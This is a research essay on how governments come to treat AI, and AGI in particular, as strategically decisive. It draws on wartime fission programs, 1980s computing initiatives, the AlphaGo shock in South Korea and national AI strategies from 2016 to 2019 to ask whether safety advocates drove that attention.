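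| 2. AI is central to national power | Rivalry, security, national leadership | Large, lasting funding across civilian and military uses | The head of government's office and the defense ministry | Secret military uses, but mostly open research |
| 3. AGI is named as a goal | AGI, defined clearly enough to exclude ordinary AI | Money set aside for AGI research | An office or program responsible for AGI | Some limits on publication |
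| 4. AGI is treated as a decisive prize | A lasting advantage for whoever is first | Chips, power and researchers moved from other uses into one or a few projects | A central command with exceptional powers | Closed sites, vetted staff and models guarded like weapon designs |

Investors can hold similar beliefs. One might buy shares in many companies that use AI, while another might put most of a fund into a single lab, hoping it will build AGI first.

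Officials' statements are easy to find, but they are ambiguous evidence of whether officials see AGI as a decisive prize. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) mentions that the White House now calls AI "superintelligence". If officials use that word for all AI, its appearance in a speech reveals little about whether they believe in a decisive prize. The paper also notes that Senator Chuck Schumer, days after the release of DeepSeek's model in January 2025, told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". That remark fits level 2, since a politician can fear losing technological leadership without thinking about AGI. Mateusz finds the same ambiguity in a 2020 report by the House Armed Services Committee, which recommended winning "the AI race". He says the argument for racing to a decisive advantage gained its current prominence in 2024.

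China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026, quoted in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, calls for exploring "pathways toward" AGI, alongside work on AI agents and models for particular industries. This is level 3 at most, because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. CNAS thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley. According to American Affairs, a policy journal, perhaps the most influential Chinese view is that AI is a general-purpose technology much like electricity.

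Government budgets are harder to fake than speeches, but they can mislead when companies do most of the AI development. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* puts US government spending on nondefense AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025. Private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The government spending seems far too small for a state that expects AGI to decide the future, but such a state might rely on companies and help them with land, electricity and export controls. Secrecy is another problem, because a state that regarded AGI as a decisive prize would try to hide its project, though it could hide research papers more easily than power plants.

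A cautious rule is to assign the highest level at which money, organization or secrecy backs up the words. Proposals need separate treatment. The Special Competitive Studies Project memo and the congressional commission's 2024 recommendation both use level 4 language, but neither committed the government to anything, so they are evidence of what the project and the commission believed.

Two invented policy statements show how this works:

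> "Artificial intelligence will decide which nations lead this century. We will train 50,000 engineers, bring AI tools to every hospital and shipyard, and triple the defense ministry's AI budget."

> "We will be the first to build artificial general intelligence, and whoever is first will never be overtaken. A new AGI Institute will award $40 million in university grants and publish all its results."

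The statement about engineers and shipyards belongs at level 2. It ties AI to national power and backs this with defense money, but it doesn't mention AGI, and it spreads the spending in a way Ding would probably like. The AGI Institute's announcement belongs at level 3 because there is an institute and some money for AGI. Its language fits level 4, but a government that believed that language would be unlikely to publish everything where its rivals could read it. If the government later moved most of the country's AI chips to a closed site, it would reach level 4 even if ministers had stopped talking about AGI.

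### Why recognizing AI's importance does not settle the question

Suppose a historian proved that no advocate influenced a national strategy full of plans for drones, exports and AI leadership. That would show the state had reached level 2 by itself, but level 4 also requires believing that AGI is achievable fairly soon and that whoever builds it first could keep the lead. Neither belief follows from the importance of AI. Ding thinks AI matters a great deal for national power, but he argues against the prize view because he expects that power to come from gradual adoption.

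The difference can be large. Suppose a state has a 90 percent chance of reaching level 2 with or without advocates, but advocates raise its chance of going on from there to level 4 from 10 percent to 40 percent. Its overall chance of treating AGI as a decisive prize then rises from 9 percent to 36 percent. In this invented case, advocates don't affect whether the state recognizes AI's importance, but they quadruple the chance that it joins a race for AGI.

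The Biden administration's record suggests that the two beliefs can arrive at different times. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that the administration imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and that its key members became increasingly concerned about AGI only afterward. But advocates may still have helped it reach level 2, since one of the people linked to the controls, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded.

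Reaching level 2 may also make the remaining steps easier to take without advocates. A government that already employs people to follow AI will hear what the labs say about AGI. Ordinary rivalry between states can also lead officials to something close to the idea of a decisive prize, even if they have never read Bostrom. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes one such belief in Washington, that the United States could use its strengths in chips, cloud computing and frontier AI to "lock in" lasting technological and geopolitical dominance.

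China offers some evidence that a government won't necessarily take those steps quickly. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* argues that China's AI strategy prioritizes long-term development, in contrast to Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. If that is right, a great power watched ChatGPT succeed and heard American labs talk constantly about AGI without coming to see AGI as a decisive prize.

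## How states noticed nuclear fission and the computing race of the 1980s

Governments had to judge the importance of atomic energy in 1939 and of intelligent computers in the early 1980s. No AI safety community existed to influence them, so these cases give some idea of what states notice without one. They don't show how often states recognize important technologies, because historians mostly forget the ones that governments overlooked.

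### Six governments hear about fission

Scientists speculated in public about atomic energy for decades before anyone knew how to release it. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces the discussion back to the discovery of radioactivity. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth a storehouse of explosives awaiting a detonator, and H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel about ten years later. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed practical atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933.

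Governments ignored nearly all of this, but the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read Wells's novel in 1932. A year later he thought of the chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. He patented the idea and offered it to the British military. The War Office saw no need to keep it secret. The Admiralty agreed in 1936 to keep it secret, but started no research.

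In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that neutrons could split uranium, a process soon named fission. By March 1939 teams in Paris and New York had shown that each fission released enough neutrons to make a chain reaction possible. Badash and colleagues found that the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge that year, though most nuclear physicists expected the next generation to build it, if anyone did.

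| Government | First known approach or inquiry | Early response |
|---|---|---|
| United States | March 1939: the physicist Enrico Fermi meets navy officials | No agreement, then a Uranium Committee in October 1939 |
| Germany | April 1939: physicists write to the education ministry and the army | An army section for nuclear physics in June 1939 |
| Britain | April 1939: physicists worried about uranium supplies reach defense officials through a member of Parliament | Small experiments, then the MAUD Committee in April 1940 |
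| France | Autumn 1939: Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group seeks help from the armaments ministry | A mission to secure Norway's stock of heavy water in March 1940, three months before France fell |
| Japan | April 1940: an army general orders a study | Research at the Riken institute from 1941 |
| Soviet Union | July 1940: the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky and colleagues write to the deputy premier | A uranium commission at the Academy of Sciences, but no bomb project |

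All six governments had at least looked into fission within about 19 months of its discovery. In most cases, though, physicists took the initiative. Japan is the clearest exception. Takeo Yasuda, who ran the army's aviation research institute, followed the scientific literature and asked a subordinate to find out whether a bomb was possible.

Germany may be another exception, but historians disagree about the order of events. Popp and de Klerk (2023) write in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* that as soon as the French results appeared in March, the army's head of research, Erich Schumann, told his staff to collect every publication on fission. Kant (2002), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, dates the army's collecting from a letter that the chemist Paul Harteck sent it in late April. If Popp and de Klerk are right, the army noticed fission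 by itself, but it could do so because it already employed physicists, including Schumann.

### Early notice and little action in Germany

In their letter, Harteck and his assistant told the army that fission would probably make possible an explosive far more powerful than any other, and that the first country to use it would have "an unsurpassable advantage over the others", in a translation quoted by the website Weapons and Warfare. The army took four months to reply. In an interview that Kant quotes, Harteck later explained the letter by saying that pure science got no support in Germany and "the War Office had the money".

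Germany never seriously tried to build a bomb, though it had what Popp and de Klerk call the world's first military office for nuclear power. Its nuclear project employed fewer than 100 people and cost about $2 million over six years, roughly a thousandth as much as the American one. A newspaper article described uranium's explosive potential in August 1939, but no Nazi leader showed interest until Albert Speer, the armaments minister, held a meeting on it in June 1942. Speer concluded that Germany could not build a bomb before the war ended.

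Popp and de Klerk argue that the scientists, and even the army's weapons office, avoided progress so that politicians would not demand a bomb. Their evidence also fits a simpler explanation. The physicist Werner Heisenberg had reported in December 1939 that a bomb would need almost pure uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, and nobody in Germany knew how to produce it in quantity. Either way, a qualified expert made the case for a decisive weapon to the German state early on, and the state did not act on it.

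### The calculation that changed British minds

British officials were just as doubtful at first. Henry Tizard, who advised the government on air defense, put the odds against an atomic bomb at 100,000 to 1. Physicists assumed that a bomb would need tons of uranium, which no airplane could carry. George Thomson, whose team in London failed to get a chain reaction in natural uranium, decided by February 1940 that the work was not worth continuing.

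Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees from Nazi Germany at the University of Birmingham, had time to think about a uranium bomb because security rules kept them out of radar research. They calculated that it would need a few kilograms of pure uranium-235. Their head of department, Mark Oliphant, took their memorandum to Tizard in March 1940, and a committee code-named MAUD began meeting the next month.

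MAUD's two reports, of July 1941, concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. *The British Mission*, on the Atomic Archive website, describes how they passed through the aircraft ministry, a scientific advisory committee and the chiefs of staff before reaching Winston Churchill. By then, British officials had known about fission for more than two years. They had paid attention to the possibility of a bomb, but committed themselves only after a calculation made it look practical.

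### What Moscow learned from silence

Soviet scientists gave their government conflicting advice about fission. In February 1941 the physicist Viktor Maslov appealed to the defense commissar to start a military program (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). Leading Moscow scientists had strongly criticized the idea, and nothing came of the appeal. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, the Kremlin became more interested after Germany invaded that June, when Soviet spies reported large British and American efforts. The spies also obtained the MAUD report.

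Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, reached the same conclusion without secret sources. In 1942 he came across recent foreign journals and noticed that they no longer carried articles on nuclear fission. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, an article marking the anniversary of his birth, recounts that he inferred that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union build one. The authorities recalled him from the front in 1943.

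The disappearance was public knowledge. TIME magazine reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one. Szilard had been campaigning for secrecy since January 1939, and American physicists agreed to withhold their papers in 1940. Their silence itself became a signal, which is consistent with Bostrom's warning about clumsy suppression.

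Flyorov's letter probably made less difference than the story suggests, since the spies' reports had begun arriving the year before. Soviet intelligence did alert the state to a strategic technology, but the programs it detected existed largely because physicists had persuaded other governments to start them.

American military intelligence did worse. In August 1940 an officer reported that Fermi was "undoubtedly a Fascist" and that Szilard was "very pro-German", and recommended against employing either of them on secret work. The New York Review of Books, which quotes the report, points out that Fermi was not a fascist and that Szilard was terrified of the Germans.

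### If Szilard had not sent his letter

In July 1939 Szilard learned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it now controlled, and went to see Albert Einstein. On August 2 Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany was probably working on a uranium bomb. The letter described a single bomb "carried by boat and exploded in a port" (quoted in Melber, 2023, *The Race for the Atomic Bomb*). Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, delivered it on October 11. Roosevelt set up the Uranium Committee, which gave Szilard and Fermi $6,000 for experiments.

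Several writers treat the Einstein letter as the start of the American bomb. The historian Michael Stoff, in *The "Einstein Letter"*, calls it a tipping point. *Dawn of a Thousand Sun* describes it as slowly setting off events that led to the Manhattan Project and Hiroshima. A postwar editor's note to Szilard's *To Stalin* credits his initiative with mobilizing the resources that produced the bomb.

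The nuclear weapons historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that the bomb depended on Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. In *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014), he notes that Roosevelt had already heard about fission and that something like the Uranium Committee might have started anyway. By early 1941 the committee had concluded that atomic bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to arrive soon. The British then sent Oliphant to make sure the Americans understood MAUD's more optimistic conclusion. He and others convinced Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, and Bush took the work away from the committee and sped it up. Wellerstein adds that the government helped create the myth of the letter's importance after the war by slipping copies of it into the official account of the project, because the bomb was harder to criticize if a famous pacifist had thought it necessary.

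The early spending partly supports both sides. Physics History Network's *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942* shows that Szilard and Fermi used the $6,000 to test graphite as a material for controlling a chain reaction, with encouraging results by May 1940. That July, the navy provided a larger sum, $100,000, for separating uranium-235. The navy's scientists had been interested since March 1939, months before the letter. But Lyman Briggs, who chaired the Uranium Committee, had agreed in May that someone should ask the navy for money, so the letter may have contributed even to this funding.

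Wellerstein has the better case about this one letter, since the decisive push came two years later, from Britain. But his counterfactual removes only Szilard's letter and leaves every other physicist in place. MAUD existed because Frisch and Peierls wrote a memorandum, and its findings influenced Washington because Oliphant kept pressing them on people. Without any scientists urging governments to act, it is hard to see who would have persuaded Roosevelt or Churchill to pay for a bomb. If the letter preempted other causes that would have had the same effect, those causes were mostly other advocates.

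Timing mattered too, even if somebody was bound to build a bomb eventually. Wellerstein thinks that without the British push the United States would probably not have had one ready by the summer of 1945. With a delay of even a few months, the war against Japan could have ended before the bomb was ready.

Fission is a favorable case for the view that states respond quickly to a new technology. Its physical mechanism was clear, and laboratories could check each other's figures. In March 1941, for example, a group in Washington measured how readily uranium-235 splits, and the estimate of how much a bomb would need rose only slightly. Nobody can do a similar calculation for AGI. The war also gave governments an urgent reason to listen.

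The physicists also had different aims from most people who warn about AGI. Oliphant wanted a bomb program, and Szilard wanted one at least as long as Germany might be building its own. Most people who warn about AGI do not want their government to rush to build it. Asking for a weapon is probably more likely to produce one than warning about it is, so the physicists' success may exaggerate how easily safety advocates could prompt a government to build AGI by accident. Still, Szilard's warning about Germany resembles more recent warnings about China, and it helped start a race against a country that was making little effort to build a bomb.

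### Japan announces a new kind of computer

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry invited foreign researchers to Tokyo to hear its plans for a "fifth generation" of computers. The machines would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge, and people would talk to them in ordinary language. A new institute began work in April 1982 on a ten-year program, which cost the government a little over ¥50 billion, or roughly $400 million.

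Britain had sent a delegation to the conference. Its government had cut support for AI in the 1970s, after a report by the mathematician James Lighthill found that the field had failed to deliver what it promised. A committee led by John Alvey of British Telecom then recommended a national program in advanced computing. The Alvey Programme began in 1983 with £350 million for five years, £200 million from the government and the rest from industry. AI was one part of it, alongside microchips, software engineering and better ways for people to use computers.

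The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, published the plan for its Strategic Computing Initiative in October 1983. DARPA asked for $600 million for the first five years and spent about $1 billion over ten. It planned to build a vehicle that could drive itself across country, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The European Community followed in 1984 with ESPRIT, a research program in information technology worth about 1.5 billion ECU (the forerunner of the euro), half of it from industry.

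These governments acted within about three years of the Tokyo conference, and the first two within about two. They were reacting to an announcement, since Japan had not yet built anything remarkable. The British reversal is especially informative because ministers had already looked at AI once and lost interest. British researchers had still not solved the problems Lighthill identified, but a competitor now appeared to believe in the technology.

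This is good evidence that rivalry can lead states to start AI programs without anyone warning that AI might end the world. The mathematician I. J. Good had written about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, but no organized movement was taking the idea to ministers. Some people did promote the rivalry, however. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of AI programs that imitate human experts, published *The Fifth Generation* with the writer Pamela McCorduck in 1983, warning Americans that Japan might take over the computer industry. DARPA had funded AI since the 1960s, and some people there already wanted a bigger program. Japan's plans made it easier to persuade Congress to fund one. Researchers and officials who stood to gain from the money did much of the work of explaining why AI mattered, which safety advocates might do today.

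The programs were also far from a race for AGI. They fit level 2 at most, because Britain and Europe mainly wanted competitive industries, and the United States wanted better weapons as well. Japan presented its plans to foreigners and published its research, which would make little sense for a government that expected the first intelligent machine to determine the global balance of power. The Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion, twice the nominal cost of Strategic Computing, in a third of the time and in the 1940s, when a dollar was worth much more.

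The interest did not last. DARPA cut its AI research sharply in the late 1980s as the technology disappointed, and in 1992 Japan's ministry offered its fifth-generation software free to anyone. A simple model of timing that assumes a state stays alert once it notices a technology would not account for this decline. The comparison with AGI is also imperfect because computers were already a large industry in 1981, so officials could easily see why losing it to Japan would hurt.

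### The warning that reached al-Qaeda

American officials warned repeatedly about biological terrorism in the late 1990s. In November 1997 Defense Secretary William Cohen appeared on television with a five-pound bag of sugar and claimed that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people.

On April 15, 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then Osama bin Laden's deputy, sent a message about such weapons to al-Qaeda's military chief. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter later found it on a computer he bought in Kabul. Despite the weapons' extreme danger, al-Zawahiri wrote, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He explained that the enemy had repeatedly expressed concern that the weapons were simple to make from easily available materials. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa'ida's Anthrax Program*, which quotes the message,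 reports that the program began the next month with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

This is probably the closest anyone will come to direct proof of an attention hazard. A decision-maker privately named the warnings as the source of the idea shortly before acting on it, and he had little reason to credit his enemies.

Even so, the message is weaker evidence than it looks. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) describes the group paying $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s. Al-Qaeda was therefore already looking for ways to kill very large numbers of people, and the warnings seem to have directed it toward one of them. The timing is also uncertain, because *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*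 (Leitenberg, 2009) dates the start of al-Qaeda's anthrax effort to 1997, possibly before Cohen's broadcast.

The program failed. Leitenberg calls the work "incompetent in the extreme" and says the group never obtained a disease-causing strain of anthrax. An account from Harvard's Belfer Center, by contrast, describes the project as sophisticated and as a probable substitute for a nuclear bomb. But the claim that such weapons were easy to make, which had partly attracted al-Zawahiri, turned out to be wrong. A warning that exaggerates how easy something is can start a project without making it likely to succeed.

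A government with its own scientists can discover more unaided than a small terrorist group can. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that a few highly sophisticated bad actors probably know, or will rediscover, anything that is easy to find, while many unsophisticated ones would never get that far without help. By this reasoning, warnings about AGI should matter least to states with strong AI research and most to those without it. But one of the paper's own examples suggests otherwise. It reports that when countries renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan, which had plenty of capable scientists, concluded that the Western powers thought such weapons useful and began developing them.

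## Why governments wrote AI strategies between 2016 and 2019

Dozens of governments published plans for AI in the years before ChatGPT, when the AI safety community was still small. Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021) treats Canada's 2017 strategy as the first national one and counts more than 30 other countries and regions with strategies by December 2020. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched more widely and found 49 countries with a strategy by the end of 2020 and 95 by the end of 2025.

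Both counts leave out general digital plans that include AI. They also begin in 2017, but SPRI, a South Korean software policy institute, lists AI plans that the American, Chinese, Japanese and South Korean governments announced in 2016.

| Date | Government | Plan | Money announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | South Korea | Plan for an "intelligent information" industry | 1 trillion won by 2020 ($840 million) |
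| October 2016 | United States | White House reports on AI policy and on research priorities | No figure |
| 2017 | Canada | Pan-Canadian AI Strategy | C$125 million ($97 million) |
| 2017 | Japan | AI Technology Strategy | No figure |
| 2017 | Finland | Finland's Age of AI | No figure |
| 2017 | United Arab Emirates | UAE Strategy for AI | No figure |
| 2018 | France | AI for Humanity | €1.5 billion to 2022 ($1.8 billion) |
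| 2018 | Britain | AI Sector Deal | £950 million ($1.3 billion) |
| 2018 | Germany | AI Made in Germany | €3 billion to 2025 ($3.6 billion) |
| 2019 | United States | American AI Initiative | No figure |

### South Korea and the "AlphaGo shock"

South Korea is the clearest case of a government reacting to a capability jump. On March 15, 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London lab DeepMind, completed a 4–1 victory over Lee Sedol, the South Korean champion of the board game Go. The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* quotes a Go correspondent who said the mood after one game was very gloomy and that "many people drank alcohol". On March 16, *The AlphaGo shock*, an editorial in the leading newspaper Korea JoongAng Daily, called for a comprehensive long-term plan.

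The Korea Herald's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* describes a "hastily-arranged" meeting at which South Korean President Park Geun-hye told officials and experts that AlphaGo had been a wake-up call. The government promised to spend 1 trillion won on AI by 2020 and to support a research institute that Samsung, LG, Hyundai Motor and three other companies had agreed to join. Park said that thanks to the "AlphaGo shock", "we have learned the importance of AI before ..." (quoted in Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*).

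A head of state named the event that changed her mind, which is unusually direct evidence. But a five-year spending plan takes longer than two days to draw up, and much of this one existed before the match.

In December 2015, 오, 윤 and colleagues (2015), in *인공지능 분야 국가경쟁력 제고 및 사업화 혁신 방안*, had already urged the government's science advisers to adopt a national AI policy. They worked at ETRI, a state electronics laboratory that stood to gain from more research funding. They complained that South Korea had no coordinated program while the United States, the European Union and Japan were investing heavily, and they quoted a forecast that the world market for "smart machines" would grow by almost 20 percent a year. One member of the team, 김 (2016), submitted *인공지능 동향분석과 국가차원 정책제언*, a journal article with proposals for a national policy, on February 15, about three weeks before the first game.

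The institute was probably not a new idea either. ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent*, published on the last day of the match, reported that companies would set it up in the first half of 2016 with the science ministry's support. Gizmodo also wrote that the institute was reportedly in the works and that AlphaGo sped up the plans considerably. SPRI dates the institute's launch to October, so the match may have sped up the announcement more than the launch itself.

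The best evidence about the money is *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, a study of investment priorities by 이, a researcher at KISTEP, the state institute that evaluates and plans research spending. The government had budgeted 135.2 billion won for AI research in 2016. From that budget, the study projected that spending would total 744.1 billion won by 2020 without any new initiative. The promised trillion won therefore left room for about 260 billion won of extra spending, roughly a quarter of the total.

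Even that quarter may not be wholly due to AlphaGo, because the government might have raised the budget for other reasons. It later went beyond its original promise. The South Korean government's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) set aside 1.7 trillion won for data, networks and AI in 2020, 50 percent more than in 2019.

AlphaGo may have had more effect on South Korea's idea of AI. Only 2.9 billion won of the 2016 budget, about 2 percent, was for machine learning, the family of methods behind AlphaGo, while brain science received 47.6 billion. Experts in the KISTEP study ranked machine learning as the most important core technology, and the study recommended spending much of the extra money on it. The study also described ministries and companies competing fiercely for the new funds, in some cases by relabeling existing projects as AI.

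This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows fairly well. Researchers had a proposal ready, and a startling event got them a president's attention. AlphaGo probably made South Korea's AI program start sooner and somewhat larger, but a program of some kind was already coming. Engineers and officials who wanted a domestic industry explained to the government why AI mattered, and there is no sign that safety advocates were among them. If a capability jump affects policy only when someone explains its importance, South Korea shows that people other than safety advocates can do the explaining.

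### What moved the other governments

Japan also acted quickly, only a month after the match. According to a document from Japan's Cabinet Office, the prime minister gave an instruction on April 12, 2016, that led to a new council on AI strategy, which first met six days later. But the same document quotes a draft growth plan from May that calls AI the key to the "fourth industrial revolution", so the government also had an economic argument for acting.

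Elsewhere AlphaGo is a weaker explanation, because most governments took much longer to publish a strategy. Of the 74 national strategies that Faveri and Bhasin analyzed, three date from 2017, five from 2018 and 18 from 2019. Some governments may have taken three years to respond to what they saw in 2016, but if AlphaGo alone had persuaded them, more strategies would probably have appeared early on.

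Copying better explains the later peak. Seven of the 13 strategies that Stanford HAI lists for 2019 came from European Union members, including Estonia, Malta and Portugal. In December 2018, the EU had adopted a coordinated plan for AI that encouraged every member to have a national strategy by mid-2019. Many of these governments were presumably following that agreement, whether or not AI's success at Go had impressed them. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that Canada, China and Finland, as early movers, set the language that later strategies adopted, though they acknowledge that the causes of this convergence have been little studied.

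Rivalry had a similar effect before there were formal strategies to copy. 오 and colleagues cited the American BRAIN Initiative, which they put at $200 million a year, and the EU's €1 billion Human Brain Project as reasons for South Korea to act. They also cited a proposal by the head of the Chinese search company Baidu for a national "China Brain" project. The American and European projects were mainly neuroscience, so the South Korean researchers were partly reacting to an AI race that their rivals had not yet entered. Such a mistake could matter a great deal if a government believed that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, though it matters little if the aim is a stronger economy.

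Talk of a fourth industrial revolution spread mainly from the World Economic Forum, whose annual meeting at Davos took up the theme in January 2016. Technology companies helped link the idea to AI. In *인공지능 기술 발전에 따른 우리나라의 현안 진단 및 정책적 시사점*, 김 told South Korean readers that executives from Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu had predicted at Davos that AI would lead this revolution and create two million jobs. JST, a Japanese science agency, later named Davos and the AlphaGo shock as sources of South Korea's interest in the fourth industrial revolution. The South Korean government used the phrase in the title of its December 2016 master plan, which Sung and Hwang (2017) cite in *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies*.

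The ETRI team took its forecasts from consultancies and market researchers, and mentioned that the consultancy Gartner had included smart machines among its top strategic technologies for 2015.

These forecasts were easier to believe because deep learning, which trains large neural networks on huge amounts of data, was already working. By 2016 an official could worry about falling behind Google without a theory of superintelligence. The ETRI study described a Google network that had learned to recognize cats using 16,000 processor cores. ETNews pointed to IBM's Watson and Google's self-driving cars, and quoted an estimate that South Korean AI was 2.6 years behind the leading countries.

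Researchers also argued for their own field, and governments sometimes put them in charge of the resulting strategy. Canada's strategy was run by CIFAR, a research institute that had supported several pioneers of deep learning when the subject was unfashionable. In France, the prime minister asked the mathematician Cédric Villani to lead the report behind the national strategy. Scientists in both countries helped define what the government should want from AI, although this does not prove that lobbying caused the spending. Researchers did not always get what they wanted. After Park's announcement, an anonymous professor of machine learning complained that South Korea was giving most of the money to industry rather than universities.

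These influences reinforced one another, so dividing the credit among them would be guesswork. AlphaGo's victory at Go, for example, was both a jump in capability and an excellent advertisement for Google. But all of these influences could move someone who had never heard of AI risk. AlphaGo is a partial exception, because DeepMind's founders had set out to build AGI, and advocates may have contributed to their belief in it.

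### What comparative studies found

Several researchers have compared the strategies systematically, and their findings mostly agree about what governments wanted.

Radu (2021) studied 12 strategies that governments published between April 2016 and February 2019, including those of South Korea, Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. According to Tjondronegoro's summary in *Strategic AI Governance* (2024), the strategies usually combined political will and public money with the interests of industry. Governments wanted AI companies to grow and helped them do so, which made it hard to tell policies for the public interest from policies for market dominance.

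Fatima and colleagues examined 34 national plans from October 2016 to January 2020. The most prominent themes were which public services and industries should use AI, followed by access to the data AI systems need. One would expect governments to write about a general-purpose technology this way.

Bareis and Katzenbach (2022) focused on the rhetoric of AI strategies from the United States, China, France and Germany, a sample that Tjondronegoro puts at 14 policy documents. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and massively disruptive, and appealed to past national greatness and international competition, but their aims differed considerably. Tran (2026) explains in *Who Can Change Course?* that Bareis and Katzenbach regard the strategies as "performative politics", meaning that these stories about the future help bring about a particular version of AI.

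If governments helped to create an AI race by announcing that one was inevitable, then each strategy is evidence of its own government's beliefs and also part of the reason other governments paid attention. This complicates the claim that states would have found out about AI anyway. It also shows that ministries could produce the language of inevitable competition themselves, without getting it from people worried about AGI.

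In the largest and most recent of these studies, Faveri and Bhasin read 74 national strategies, listed recurring themes and recorded which strategies contained each.

| Theme | Strategies containing it (of 74) |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

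Four out of five strategies wanted their country to become a leader in AI, but only one in five made national security a goal. Leadership usually meant research, skills and competitive companies. Faveri and Bhasin caution that security may be a less common goal than expected because many governments deal with it in separate defense strategies. Their analysis also excluded 11 strategies that were not in English.

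AGI is not among the themes they discuss. They recommend that future studies add AI safety frameworks, access to computing power and control over data, because these are more prominent in newer strategies. This suggests that safety in the advocates' sense was at most a marginal subject in the first wave. The near-universal references to ethics mostly concerned privacy, transparency and trust. A 2020 review of 30 national and two regional strategies, described by Stanford HAI, found that very few contained in-depth analysis of AI's effects on human rights, while the strategies were much more specific about competitiveness and innovation.

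### What the governments thought about AGI

The United States considered AGI explicitly. In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by a committee of the National Science and Technology Council. The committee described the fear that AI might improve itself until it far surpassed humans. It agreed with most private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and judged that long-term concerns about it should have little effect on current policy.

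The committee reasoned that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with the safety, security and privacy problems that AI already posed, and invest in research on the longer-term ones. This resembles the argument that convincing governments about AGI adds little because they already do most of what a believer would want. But the committee was considering how to manage risks, and did not ask whether a government that expected AGI soon would try to build it first.

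The committee published its report seven months after AlphaGo's victory, with access to some of the best technical advice in the world, and still thought AGI was remote. It evidently had not come to see AGI as a prize within reach because of AlphaGo, which counts against the premise that governments would have learned the same lesson from capability jumps as from advocates. Later jumps were much larger, though, and governments could have learned more from them.

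The report is also evidence against a simple version of Karnofsky's story, in which the listener remembers only that AI will be powerful. The White House committee had heard that AI could become both powerful and dangerous, and it set both ideas aside as matters for the distant future. Hearing about superintelligence was not enough to make Washington want it. The committee did recommend monitoring how close other countries were to major AI milestones, which would be a sensible precaution if it expected the question to come back.

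Germany's 2018 AI strategy distinguished "strong" AI, which would match or exceed human intelligence, from "weak" AI, which solves particular problems. So the German government knew about the concept of AGI when it chose to direct its policy toward weak AI.

The ETRI study came closer to treating very advanced AI as a reason for haste. It cited a popular book of forecasts that predicted a "singularity" in 2045, when people and machines would become impossible to tell apart. The study then concluded that South Korea could no longer put off AI research. That date is best known from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who was much more hopeful about the singularity than most safety advocates. But the study mentioned the singularity only in passing, after market forecasts and foreign budgets, and its proposals concerned driverless cars, medical software and digital assistants.

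### Recognition levels and signs of advocates

Most of these governments belong at level 1, meaning they treated AI as a useful sector. Britain is the clearest example, because its strategy was a deal with an industry. Canada, Finland, Japan and Germany also focused on research, skills and economic benefits. The United Arab Emirates showed strong commitment by having a ministry of AI, but in 2018 it signed an agreement with India to encourage investment in startups. South Korea's president took charge of the response herself, which might suggest level 2, but her stated reasons were new industries and jobs. Youth unemployment had just reached a record 12.5 percent.

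France is probably at level 2. Defense was one of the four priority sectors in its AI strategy, the armed forces ministry shared responsibility for the strategy, and the government committed €1.5 billion. The United States had also reached level 2 by 2019, when the White House launched the American AI Initiative to maintain American leadership. The initiative had no budget of its own, but the Pentagon was already spending heavily on AI, and civilian agencies allocated $973.5 million to AI research for 2020. AI also came up in congressional bills and reports more than three times as often in 2019 and 2020 as in the previous two years.

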